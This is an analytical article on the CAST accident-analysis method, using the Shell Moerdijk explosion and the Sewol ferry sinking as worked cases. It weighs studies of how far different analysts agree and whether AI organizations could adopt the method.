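# CAST accident analysis in AI organizations: analyst disagreement, effort and barriers to adoption

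## How a CAST analysis works

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for explaining an accident or incident. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it out of her work on the safety of software-controlled systems. An analyst who uses CAST asks why the people, machines and organizations that should have controlled a danger did not do so, starting with the equipment and moving up through management to suppliers and regulators. Analysts have applied it to chemical explosions, air crashes and train derailments. The method is not specific to those industries, so a company that builds AI systems could use it on its own incidents. Whether it should depends on whether two analysts would reach the same result, how much time and skill the work takes, and whether a quicker version would still find the organizational causes.

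### Accidents in which nothing broke

Investigators have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. For example, water corrodes a tank, and the weakened metal reaches a pressure at which the tank explodes. Breaking any link would prevent the explosion, so the natural remedy is a stronger part or an extra barrier. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) accepts that this reasoning suited the simpler electromechanical systems of the past. But she recalls that by about 2000 she had grown discouraged, because engineers' diligent safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. Software was a large part of the problem. It does not wear out as a pump does, but the instructions its developers wrote can be unsafe in the plant or aircraft where it runs.

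She replaces the chain with an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and CAST is the procedure for applying that model to a past loss. In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within limits called safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure for a reactor. A loss happens when the controls that should enforce a constraint are missing or too weak. A broken valve can violate a constraint, but so can parts that all work as designed and interact badly.

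The 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 illustrates this clearly. At Lexington in Kentucky, the crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for their aircraft. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, includes an analysis of the crash by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, which lists "None" under "failures" of the aircraft. The crew's airport chart did not match the taxi route, which construction work had changed. The airport had faxed a notice of the change to the airline, but the airline's internal process left it out of the crew's flight papers. In the tower, one tired controller was handling both ground traffic and radar. An investigator who looked only for a broken part would find nothing wrong with the aircraft and would be left blaming the two pilots.

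### The control loop

STAMP borrows its basic unit, the control loop, from control engineering. A controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. A thermostat does this with a boiler, and a plant manager does it with a shift of operators. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the process's current state, and it updates that model from feedback. Software stores the model as a set of variables, and Leveson calls a person's process model a mental model.

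A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may take an action that creates a hazard, omit one that the situation needs, act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long. Very often the reason is that the controller's process model does not match the facts. It may have been wrong from the start, through poor training or a design error, or the feedback that should have corrected it may have been missing, false or late. In a hypothetical AI case, a release manager could follow every rule and still approve an unsafe model because they believe the safety tests covered that version, when the tests covered an earlier one.

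Control loops are arranged in levels. The operator controls the plant, the plant's management controls the operator's work, head office oversees the management, and a regulator oversees the company. The control structure is a diagram of all these levels, with control actions running down and feedback running up. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson counts procedures, shared values and company culture as controls alongside direct orders, since all of them limit what people at the level below are likely to do.

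### The steps, worked through on one explosion

Leveson's Moerdijk analysis is a useful example because it is complete and more than seventy pages long. On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, injuring two people and throwing debris as far as 800 metres. Staff were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, a bed of pellets that speeds up the reaction, which required soaking the pellets in liquid ethylbenzene and warming the unit. The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) published the findings of its investigation in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). Leveson reworked those findings with CAST for a European Union benchmarking exercise in 2016 and 2017. She had no access to Shell beyond public documents, and where evidence was missing she wrote down the question an investigator should have asked.

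The analyst begins by stating the loss, the hazard and the constraints that failed to hold. A loss can be almost anything people want to avoid, from deaths to lost production or a damaged reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Moerdijk had two hazards: exposure of workers or the public to toxic chemicals, and explosion or fire. Leveson listed three constraints under each, including that the chemicals must stay under control at all times, so that no reaction can run away. The list takes up less than a page, but it sets the scope of the rest of the analysis. For example, the Moerdijk analysis covers emergency services because one constraint concerns the response to a fire.

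The analyst then makes a table that lists each event with the questions it raises. For example, one row records that an automatic device closed the outlet through which gas normally left the reactor. Its questions are whether the operators could see that this had happened, and whether anyone had noticed, when designing the unit, that the plant needed both to keep liquid out of the exhaust and to let gas into it. Leveson uses the table mainly to decide what to ask, and it explains nothing by itself. The order of these early steps can vary. In her 2011 book the events come first, but in her Moerdijk analysis she drew the control structure before tabulating them.

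The control structure is a diagram. For Moerdijk, it has the reactor at the bottom, then the process control system (the software that runs the plant), the operators, plant operations and safety management, and above those Shell's corporate bodies, including Shell Projects and Technology, which designed the unit. Dutch regulators are above both the company and the emergency services, and the catalyst supplier is to one side. The analyst also lists each box's responsibilities. The MIT notes advise starting from the physical process and adding a controller only where it helps to explain a weakness already found, so analysts can draw different diagrams of the same accident. Leveson conceded that her diagram almost surely did not match Shell's real organization, but she thought this mattered little because somebody should have held each responsibility. That defence is reasonable for the finding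 that nobody properly checked the work instructions, but weaker for findings that depend on who knew what.

The main work then starts at the bottom of the diagram and moves upward. The analyst first records failures and unsafe interactions in the physical plant. Too little liquid reached some of the pellets, which left dry zones where the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst. The heat could not escape, so hot spots formed that the few temperature sensors did not detect. The reaction also gave off gas. Meanwhile, liquid had risen too high in a neighbouring vessel, and the protective device shut the outlet to keep that liquid away from the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The device worked as designed, but closing the outlet trapped the gas. Pressure rose from a normal 7 bar to at least 93 bar in about two minutes. The relief valves could not keep up because their designers had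 not planned for such a fast rise.

Leveson concluded that no physical control failed until the reactor and the vessel burst. However, the control system carried out a reset after an earlier high-level alarm that night but not after the second. The Dutch investigators could not establish why, and Leveson wanted a close look at the software. The claim that everything worked as designed is therefore better supported for the valves and protective devices than for the control software.

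For every human or organizational controller, the analyst records its responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model, and the context in which it acted. The Moerdijk analysis presents these in tables, one for each unsafe action, with the reasons on the left and unanswered questions on the right. The operator's worst-looking action was adding heat when the unit was already heading for a runaway. He believed it was warming too slowly. His screens displayed the temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and the readings fluctuated so much that the rate was hard to judge by eye. The design called for heating at 30°C per hour, but the work instructions omitted that figure, so the operator, the team leader and a process engineer had agreed on 50°C. Neither the operator nor the team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which happened every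 three or four years. The alarms did not worry them, because earlier restarts had led people to expect unstable levels and repeated alarms.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes advise, "Assume nobody comes to work to do a bad job," and much of CAST's procedure follows from this assumption. The operator's choice looks careless in hindsight, so the analyst has to find out why it looked sensible at half past nine that evening. Leveson leaves blame to the courts. In 2019, a court in Den Bosch fined Shell €2.5 million over the explosion, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019).

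Answers at one level raise questions at the next. The heating rate, for example, was missing from the instructions because panel operators had written them from the 2011 version, which was itself based on the 2007 version, and details had been lost along the way. The operators had not used the designers' manual because they found it too intricate to follow. Shell Projects and Technology approved the instructions anyway. Following the manual would not have fully solved the problem. The nitrogen flow that night was 240 kilograms an hour. The designers had calculated that the unit needed 475 to spread the liquid over the pellets, but Shell later worked out that it needed about 1,700.

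The most consequential belief, that ethylbenzene was inert, was older than the plant. Shell's engineers had held it since 1977, when the company warmed the liquid to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and saw no reaction. The catalyst changed over the years, and in 2011 the supplier altered its production process in a way that left considerably more of a reactive chromium compound in the pellets. The supplier's safety information sheet reflected this, but nobody there pointed it out to Shell. In its 2014 risk screening, Shell assumed that the new pellets behaved like the old ones, and it ran no laboratory test. KIVI's *Boom what happened* reports that Shell's principal technical safety engineer later gave Dutch chemical engineers much the same account, saying that nobody had tested the reaction because everyone took the liquid to be inert. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion* describes two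 earlier warnings. There was a runaway reaction at Moerdijk in 1999, and Shell failed to learn enough from a 2010 incident at a joint venture in Nanhai, China.

CAST examines the regulators, at the top of the diagram, in the same way as the operators. Short of staff and time, they mainly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper and made a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. Shell Moerdijk scored among the best companies they inspected, and a good score could mean fewer inspection days. In the five years before the explosion, inspectors looked only once at how the company identified hazards. They rated it "moderate" and did not check later whether it had improved. Their process model was of a well-run plant, and the limited inspections gave them little information that could have corrected it.

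After examining each controller, the analyst looks across all of them for systemic factors. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The events are the "what". The conditions that directly produced them, such as a bad valve design or an operator who missed a signal, are the "who" and "how". Systemic factors, such as production pressure, weak feedback and changes that nobody assessed, are the "why". They contribute to many accidents, so fixing them should prevent more than a repeat of the last one. At Moerdijk, the missing heating rate, the neglected nitrogen flow and the untested catalyst shared a systemic factor. In each case, something had changed and nobody had reassessed the risk, although Shell had a procedure for doing so. Managers also judged the plant's safety mainly by its number of leaks, which was falling.

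This part of the analysis is a written discussion under a few headings, such as communication, safety culture and change over time. It is based on less evidence than the other parts. The plant had surveyed its safety culture once in four years and questioned 28 of its more than 800 employees, so Leveson had to infer the culture mostly from how people had behaved.

The last step is to make recommendations. Leveson put hers in a table that lists each component's role in the accident beside the changes it needs. She recommended that the supplier flag changes to its product clearly, that engineers record their safety assumptions and retest them when something relevant changes, and that regulators concentrate on the riskiest work, including restarts. She admitted knowing very little about chemical engineering, so she left fixes to the reactor itself to a qualified chemical engineer. The Institution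 of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew four lessons from the same explosion, on reaction testing, management of change, operating procedures and control during start-up. These are sensible, but they are all addressed to whoever designs or runs a plant, and none concerns the regulator or head office.

CAST contributed less to this analysis than the length of the document suggests. The Dutch Safety Board had gathered nearly all the facts, including those about the regulators, and Leveson called its report much better than most. She wrote that her recommendations were similar to the Board's but more extensive and detailed. She mainly added an ordering of the facts by controller and a long list of questions that the Board's report had left open, such as why Shell had assigned people without restart experience to the job. The example shows clearly how the method works, but it cannot show that a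 second analyst would have produced the same tables.

### Two neighbouring methods

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is also based on STAMP, and much of the research on how people fare with these methods concerns STPA. *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, presents it as a technique for hazard analysis, which means looking for ways a loss could happen before one does. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists control actions that could be unsafe, and works out scenarios that might lead to them. CAST uses the same diagram and vocabulary, but its analysts have logs and witnesses to work from and hindsight to distort their judgment, while STPA analysts have to imagine what could go wrong. Results from one method therefore apply only partly to the other.

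In root cause analysis (RCA), by contrast, the investigator works back along the chain of events to one or a few causes that somebody can fix. Postmortems, the written reviews that software companies produce after outages, usually follow this pattern. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, written by a software engineer, describes an outage in which a customer's requests hung for almost two hours. Support staff traced the fault through exhausted threads and corrupted data to two settings that clashed when both were on. They named that combination as the root cause and promised to make it impossible. In a CAST analysis of the same outage, the engineer asked whether operations staff routinely changed such settings without consulting anyone, and why one service called another with no time limit. A developer had also enabled one program to do several tasks at once without considering whether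 the connected services could cope, and the engineer asked why design or code review had not caught this. The comparison is a little unfair, since the support staff were writing to placate a customer, and a stubborn root cause analyst might have kept asking why. But RCA lets an investigator stop once there is something to fix. This also makes it attractive, because a team can make one repair and end the investigation, while a CAST analyst gives managers a list of problems, some of which they cannot solve.

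### Reliability and validity

Research on CAST often refers to reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency. A method has good inter-rater reliability if several analysts who study the same accident separately identify much the same causes, and good intra-rater reliability if one analyst who repeats an analysis months later agrees with the earlier version. Validity is correctness, which can only be approximated by testing how closely an analysis matches an outside standard, usually an analysis by experts.

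Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the Moerdijk case, Shell's engineers had agreed for decades that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, but it did. Similarly, two accident analysts who both leave the regulator off the diagram will both miss whatever the regulator contributed. A shared method can encourage such omissions. Leveson (2004), writing in *Safety Science*, pointed out that an accident model influences which data investigators collect and which factors they count as causes, so it can act as a filter. She was criticizing chain-of-events models, but the argument also applies to STAMP.

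Disagreement is harder to interpret because it can come from error or from incomplete analysis. If one analyst finds that the operators could see the rate of heating and another finds that they could not, at least one of them is mistaken. But when one names the leak statistics as a factor and the other names the supplier's information sheet, both may be right but incomplete. For an accident with dozens of contributory factors, two error-free lists can have little overlap.

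## Published CAST analyses of the same accident

One published comparison has quantified this kind of overlap for the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that capsized on 16 April 2014 on its way from Incheon to the island of Jeju. Of the 476 people on board, 304 died. *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea* (Kwon and Leveson, 2017) reports that the ship was carrying about twice its permitted cargo, much of it badly secured, and less than half the ballast water it needed to stay stable. The third mate ordered two five-degree turns to starboard. During the second, the ferry leaned sharply to port, the cargo slid, and water came in through doors that did not seal.

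*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking. Two used AcciMap, an older method that maps contributory factors and the links between them across levels from equipment to government. The other two used STAMP. The factors in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, compared with 38% for the two AcciMap analyses. The overlap between methods was as low as 8%. Filho and colleagues concluded that a more structured method like STAMP can help make accident analysis more reliable.

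The 65% figure is fairly good for two teams working separately on a disaster with this many causes, but a manager who had commissioned only one analysis would have missed a substantial part of what the other found.

### What the percentages measure

Filho and colleagues measure reliability by the overlap between analyses that use the same method, and validity by the overlap between analyses that use different methods. Their measure of reliability is close to the usual meaning, but their measure of validity is odd because neither AcciMap nor STAMP is a standard that the other should match. The 8% may be only the bottom of a range, since the researchers wrote "as low as" and there are four ways to pair an AcciMap analysis with a STAMP one.

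Some of the gap between methods may come from wording. An AcciMap might have a box labelled "overloading", while the nearest entry in Kwon and Leveson's table for the captain is that he gave no command to stop the overloading. Whether these count as one factor or two depends on how strictly the reader matches them.

The same three researchers had made the comparison before in *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), which reported an overlap of 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. Both versions covered two AcciMap and two STAMP analyses of the Sewol accident. If these were the same four documents, the figures can only have changed because the researchers listed, grouped or matched the factors differently. The changes are fairly small, and STAMP's lead was 30 points in the first version and 27 in the second, so the ranking of the two methods is more credible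 than either percentage alone.

The comparing researchers included Jun and Waterson, who had co-written an AcciMap analysis of the Sewol accident that was probably one of the four. The other AcciMap analysis was probably *Applying the AcciMap methodology to investigate the tragic Sewol Ferry accident* by Lee, Moh and colleagues (2017). The comparison favoured STAMP, so there is little reason to suspect Jun and Waterson of bias towards their own method. Still, they would have known what the entries in their own analysis meant, and would have had to interpret everyone else's.

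### How merging and splitting factors changes the result

A simple way to calculate overlap is to divide the number of factors both analysts found by the number of distinct factors found by either. Suppose analysts A and B have studied the same ferry accident. Both name overloading, poor lashing of cargo, too little ballast, an unsafe modification and a superficial inspection. A adds that the company ignored the captain's warnings, that the crew lacked training and that the doors leaked. B adds that the captain did not report the risks and that the rescue was slow. They share five of the ten factors, so the overlap is 50%.

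Someone comparing the two lists could reasonably merge similar factors first. The ignored warnings and the unreported risks are both cases of poor feedback from the ship to the company, so they could count as one shared factor. Alternatively, the overloading, lashing and ballast could all go under "unsafe loading".

| How the factors are counted | Shared | Only A | Only B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
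| As the analysts listed them | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5/10 = 50% |
| Two feedback factors merged | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6/9 = 67% |
| Three loading factors merged | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3/8 = 38% |

The analyses are identical in all three rows, yet the result ranges from 38% to 67%. That range is about as wide as the gap between AcciMap and STAMP in the Sewol comparison. These lists are very short, and a single merger would change the result much less in a list of fifty factors, but longer lists require many more decisions about what to merge.

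The amount of overlap also depends on the denominator. The five shared factors make up 63% of A's list and 71% of B's. Filho and colleagues define their measure as the "degree of overlap", which could mean either percentage.

Kwon and Leveson's table for the captain lists, among his unsafe decisions, that he did not report safety issues to the safety team and management. It also lists, as context, that the logistics team and management had ignored his safety reports. Perhaps he had reported problems for a while and then given up. Much as in the feedback example, someone comparing analyses could count these entries as two factors or as one broken feedback channel, and could match either of them to something in another analysis.

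STAMP may have an advantage in this kind of count because its analysts work with the same few categories, such as unsafe control actions and flawed process models, so their entries tend to look alike. AcciMap analysts have more freedom in wording each box. Part of STAMP's higher score could therefore come from analysts describing factors in similar words, although consistent wording is useful to a company that wants to compare its incidents.

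A more serious weakness is that the percentage gives every factor equal weight. Two analysts could reach 65% by agreeing about the cargo, the ballast and the crew while disagreeing about every organization on shore. People use CAST mainly to find organizational causes, so a separate percentage for each level of the control structure would be much more informative.

### The two STAMP analyses

One of the STAMP analyses was probably Kim, Nazir and Øvergård (2016), *A STAMP-based causal analysis of the Korean Sewol ferry accident*. The other was probably Kwon (2016), *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT. Kwon and Leveson's conference paper of the same name is less likely, because they presented it in July 2017, after the first version of the comparison had been accepted for publication in December 2016.

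It matters which of Kwon's two documents the researchers used. The thesis examines two hazards, the capsizing of the ferry and the failure to rescue everyone on board, while the conference paper covers only the capsizing. The rescue is important because the ferry was leaning at 30 degrees by 8.50 in the morning and did not reach 69 degrees until 10.07, so a better evacuation might have saved many people even after the ship was lost.

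Kim and colleagues examined the reasoning behind the decisions that led to the high death toll, and found that unsafe interactions among components played a vital part. A study of the death toll has to consider the evacuation and rescue as well as the ship's stability, so Kwon's thesis is the closer match in scope. Kim and colleagues call their work a STAMP-based analysis, while Kwon names CAST and follows its nine steps. The 65% is therefore evidence about analyses that share an accident model but may not have shared a procedure.

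A difference in scope can lower the overlap between two analyses even when the analysts don't disagree. Suppose one analyst finds 40 factors behind a capsizing, and another finds the same 40 plus 30 more behind the failed rescue. They agree about everything they both examined, but their overlap is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

Kwon and Leveson's control structure diagram runs from the ship to the national government and includes the bodies that took part in the rescue, but they examined only some of these controllers, as the table shows. Officers of the Korea Shipping Association, a trade association of shipping businesses, approved departures, and the Korea Register of Shipping inspected and certified ships.

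| Level | Controllers examined for the capsizing | In the diagram but not examined |
|---|---|---|
| On board | Captain, regular captain, first mate, third mate, helmsman | Chief engineer, engineers, guest service |
| Company and contractors | President, safety director, associate logistics manager, loading foreman, lashing workers | Shipbuilder, life-raft inspection company |
| Inspection bodies | Shipping Association officer and manager, Register inspector | None |
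| Coast guard | Officers in Incheon who reviewed the ferry's operating manual | Headquarters, Mokpo group, Jindo traffic service, patrol vessel, helicopters |
| Government | Minister of Oceans and Fisheries | National government, emergency call centre |

Most of the omissions follow from leaving out the rescue. The shipbuilder's omission is harder to explain, because it carried out the modifications that made the ferry less stable, and Kwon and Leveson treat those modifications as an important part of the accident. They examine the inspector who approved the work and the company that ordered it, but not the shipbuilder. A second analyst could easily have included it and found a new group of factors. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (2023)* similarly notes that in STPA the control structure varies with the analyst's perspective and has a large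 effect on the results.

Kwon and Leveson also left out deliberate illegal actions, because two official reports had already dealt with them. In their timeline, the Shipping Association's officer received invented figures from the ferry for its passengers, vehicles and cargo about half an hour after departure. The captain's table does not include this. The exclusion suits a method that tries to avoid blame, but it meant they did not examine why the officer had no way to check the figures, a question CAST is well suited to answer.

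### Recommendations

The two versions of the comparison describe the recommendations differently. In 2017, Filho and colleagues found that each study's recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. In the later version, they wrote that the STAMP analyses produced a wider range of recommendations, spread over several levels of the system, while the AcciMap analyses tended to address the system as a whole. These findings are compatible, but the first suggests that the differences came from the analysts and the second that they came from the methods. With only two analyses per method, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

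Kwon and Leveson's recommendations cover many levels, from equipment for weighing the cargo up to the ministry's oversight of the inspection bodies. Several come directly from tracing what each party knew. After the modifications, the Register had cut the permitted cargo to less than half the previous weight and required about four times as much ballast, but the company's management kept thinking in terms of the old figures. The Shipping Association's officer did not properly understand how much ballast the ferry needed, partly because of poor communication with the Register. He checked only the load line, a mark on the hull that shows how deep a ship sits in the water. An overloaded ferry could pass that check by carrying less ballast, which made it more likely to capsize.

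Kwon and Leveson therefore recommended that the Register send load limits and ballast figures directly to the Shipping Association and the coast guard. They also suggested giving the association's officers full authority to cancel a voyage, but noted that the association represented shipping companies. The Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal, which had investigated the accident with root cause analysis, had recommended installing a weigh station on the quay, improving training, and including the minimum ballast in the operating manual. The CAST analysis repeats the substance of several of these measures and adds changes to the relations between organizations, including the ministry's supervision of the two inspection bodies.

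But the scope of the analysis also limits its recommendations. The 2017 paper recommends nothing about evacuation because the capsizing is the only hazard it analyzes. Anyone who compared it with a study of the death toll would find very different recommendations, and might wrongly attribute the difference to the analysts' judgment.

### Agreement that comes from shared sources

Kwon relied on the tribunal's report, a report by the national audit board, and court testimony collected in a book by Oh Jun-Ho. Other researchers analysing the Sewol from documents would probably have started from mostly the same official findings. The tribunal had already named the priority given to profit, the failure to inspect the cargo, the lack of training in loading and lashing, and the neglect of the new ballast and cargo requirements. Two analysts could copy these four factors into their tables and agree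 on them before applying any method.

This probably makes the 65% higher than it would be for two teams investigating an accident from the beginning. Such teams would also have to choose whom to interview and which records to request, and each choice could lead them to different causes. But the published analyses also differed in scope and purpose, which would lower the figure. Kwon wanted to demonstrate CAST as well as explain the accident, and Kim and colleagues wanted to illustrate what STAMP could offer the maritime industry. One accident is not enough to determine which effect was larger. Workshop experiments can at least give every analyst the same material and task.

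Shared sources can also lead analysts to share a mistake or a gap. The Korean tribunal's original investigation listed an unreasonably sharp turn as a root cause. Kwon and Leveson more cautiously wrote that it was still unclear how the helmsman had made the second turn, but none of their recommendations concerns the steering equipment. Years later, the tribunal found that a steering malfunction had contributed to the accident, along with the destabilizing modifications, according to gCaptain's *Report Reveals Technical and Human Failures in 2014 Sewol Ferry Disaster*. If two earlier analyses had both left out the steering gear, their overlap score would not have dropped.

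## Controlled tests of analyst agreement and accuracy

Two workshop studies by Adam Hulme, a safety researcher at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, and colleagues tested CAST by having every participant analyze the same accident from the same material. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) tested validity by comparing newly trained participants' analyses with an expert analysis. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2023) tested reliability by comparing participants' analyses with each other's and with their own from a month earlier.

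Both studies also covered AcciMap and AcciNet, a newer method that describes an accident through the network of tasks people were carrying out. CAST produced more agreement between analysts than either, but none of the three reached the level the researchers considered acceptable. All five researchers had helped develop AcciNet, so they had no obvious reason to favour CAST. One of them, Patrick Waterson, had also worked on the Sewol comparison.

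### How the reliability workshops ran

The test accident involved an AI system, which is unusual in research on CAST. On 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Hulme and colleagues chose the collision because it was well documented publicly and because failures at several levels contributed to it, which suited all three methods.

The participants worked in safety or in human factors, the study of how people interact with the systems around them. Forty-three came to the first round of one-day workshops in October 2020. Seven dropped out before the second round four weeks later and six gave incomplete data, leaving 30 people to compare.

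Each day began with a talk on systems thinking. For each method, participants then had some training and practiced in small groups for half an hour by analyzing the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. They checked their results against the official investigation, then spent an hour analyzing the Uber collision alone, under exam conditions. They could ask how the method worked but could not discuss their answers.

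For CAST, each participant received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms (in effect, the arrows on the diagram) and a list of 17 contributory factors. They had to assign each factor to the mechanism where it belonged, then classify it using a standard list of control and feedback failures. An invented example of a factor is "nobody noticed that test drivers were not watching the road". One analyst could assign it to the company's supervision of its drivers, and another to the feedback managers should have received on how the drivers behaved.

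### Measuring agreement

The researchers scored the answers with signal detection theory, which engineers developed for judging how well somebody picks out a real signal from noise. It treats one analysis as a prediction of another. Suppose analyst A's answers are the prediction and analyst B's are the outcome. For every possible pairing of a factor with a mechanism, there are four cases:

- a hit (H), where both analysts chose the pairing
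- a false alarm (FA), where A chose it and B did not
- a miss (M), where B chose it and A did not
- a correct rejection (CR), where neither chose it

The hit rate is the share of B's choices that A also made, and the false alarm rate is the share of the pairings B left alone that A chose anyway:

Hit rate = H / (H + M)

False alarm rate = FA / (FA + CR)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts:

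MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means each analyst chose exactly what the other rejected. Hulme and colleagues called 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong.

These measures are easier to judge with a hypothetical case the size of the CAST task. Analysts A and B both assign each of 17 factors to one of 14 mechanisms, so there are 17 × 14 = 238 possible pairings. They agree on 10 factors and disagree on seven. With B's answers as the reference, each disagreement produces a false alarm for the mechanism A chose and a miss for the one B chose.

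| | B chose the pairing | B did not |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the pairing | 10 hits | 7 false alarms |
| A did not | 7 misses | 214 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 10/17, or 0.59. The false alarm rate is 7/221, or 0.03. The MCC is (10 × 214 − 7 × 7) / (17 × 221), or 0.56.

The false alarm rate looks excellent even though the analysts disagreed about seven of the 17 factors. An analyst who assigns a factor to one mechanism automatically rejects the 13 others, and most of those rejections match the other analyst's. If A and B had disagreed about every factor, there would have been 17 false alarms and 204 correct rejections, and the rate would have been only 0.08. The researchers set 0.20 as the highest acceptable rate, which no pair of analysts could exceed in a task like this one. Hulme and colleagues acknowledge that the low rates result from the design.

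The hit rate is therefore the main figure. The MCC also corrects for chance agreement, since two people guessing at random would agree on about one factor in 14. When both analysts place every factor exactly once, as here, the MCC equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The researchers wanted a hit rate above 0.80, at the strict end of the 70–80% that earlier studies had used, so two analysts would need to agree on at least 14 of the 17 factors.

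### Agreement between analysts

To compare participants with one another, Hulme and colleagues picked ten of the 30, from various fields, who had at least five to ten years of practical experience. They used the answers from the second workshop, after everyone had done the training twice. The table gives the median scores.

| | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate for placing factors | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
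| Hit rate for the second task | 0.56 (classifying) | 0.27 (linking factors) | 0.44 (classifying) |
| Hit rate for both tasks together | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MCC for both tasks together | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The CAST hit rate of 0.57 means that a typical analyst reproduced somewhat more than half of a colleague's answers. That is a good deal better than guessing, but the analysts were working from the same diagram and list of factors. Of the 90 CAST comparisons between analysts, only 14 had a hit rate above 0.80 for assigning factors, and only three did for classifying them.

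This kind of disagreement can matter in practice because the mechanism often determines who has to change something. If the unwatched test drivers count as a supervision failure, the company might appoint more supervisors. If they count as a feedback failure, it might install a camera that alerts managers. But the score includes no partial credit, so an analyst who picks the neighbouring arrow between the same two controllers scores no better than one who blames the wrong organization.

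The task also made participants assign each factor to one part of the system, whereas a normal CAST analysis can record it under several. At Moerdijk, for example, a full report would record the missing heating rate under both the operators and Shell's designers. If the workshop participants had received such a factor, one might have assigned it to the operators and another to the designers. This would have counted as a disagreement even if they held the same view of the accident. Some of the measured disagreement probably arose this way, but the published scores don't show how much.

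### Why CAST scored higher than the other methods

CAST's lead over AcciMap comes almost entirely from the second task. The two methods were close when participants only had to place factors, at 0.61 and 0.57. In the second task, AcciMap users had to draw the links between 37 factors, while CAST users chose from a list of failure types, which gave them far fewer ways to differ. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people draw causal links inconsistently, but weaker evidence that using CAST would make them more consistent on the same question.

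CAST probably also benefited from having fewer factors to place. Participants had an hour for each method, with 17 factors to place using CAST, 35 using AcciNet and 37 using AcciMap. They therefore had about three and a half minutes per factor with CAST, but little more than a minute and a half with AcciMap. The shorter list may also have contained fewer ambiguous factors. However, each choice was harder with CAST, because users had to choose among 14 mechanisms rather than AcciMap's eight levels.

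Participants also appear to have used the methods in a fixed order, with AcciMap first, CAST second and AcciNet last. They had already spent an hour thinking about the Uber collision before they reached CAST. This could have raised the CAST scores a little, although it had no visible benefit for the AcciNet scores.

Hulme and colleagues report that CAST's lead is statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001 for the MCC. These p-values overstate the evidence, because the tests appear to treat 90 comparisons among ten people as separate observations. The researchers compared each of the 45 pairs of analysts in both directions, so each analyst appears in 18 comparisons, and one unusually careless or careful person would influence all 18. The gap between 0.49 and 0.31 is still large enough to take seriously, and the Sewol comparison found a difference in the same direction, but a different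 ten people could have produced a noticeably different gap.

Consistency is only one reason to choose a method. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Models and methods for collision analysis*, compared eight methods on the same Uber collision as part of a project on setting up a road collision investigation branch in Britain. They judged the methods on systemic, theoretical, methodological and practical criteria, and recommended AcciMap.

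### Agreement with one's own earlier analysis

All 30 participants provided data for the comparison of October with November. CAST had no advantage. The mean MCC was 0.47 for CAST, 0.49 for AcciMap and 0.48 for AcciNet, and differences this small could easily arise by chance. CAST's mean hit rate over both tasks was 0.54.

Participants were better at repeating their placement of factors (mean hit rate 0.66) than their classification of them (0.43). For placement, the most and least consistent participants differed by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one person reproduced nearly all of their placements and another reproduced hardly any. A company that trained and relied on a single analyst could end up with someone at either extreme.

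Oddly, analysts' classifications matched their colleagues' (0.56) more closely than their own from a month earlier (0.43). The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. The comparison between people used ten experienced participants who had all completed two rounds of training. The comparison over time used each person's first and second attempts, so anyone who understood the method better at the second, in November, would score as inconsistent. Some of the apparent unreliability may therefore be learning, and a third workshop would have helped to distinguish learning from real inconsistency. One figure is a median and the other a mean, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

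Hulme and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the classification scheme, which critics had already said suits engineered systems better than social ones. They suggest developing a more user-friendly version, which seems sensible. Analysts can fairly easily tell whether a pressure sensor gave false feedback, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a manager who ignored a report was missing feedback or failed to act on it. A company's own incidents will include many cases like the manager's.

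### Accuracy against an expert analysis

In the 2021 study, Hulme and colleagues scored participants against an expert analysis, using the same kind of counts. The three methods achieved similar, moderate results, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. They concluded that such methods need further research before people can use them with confidence.

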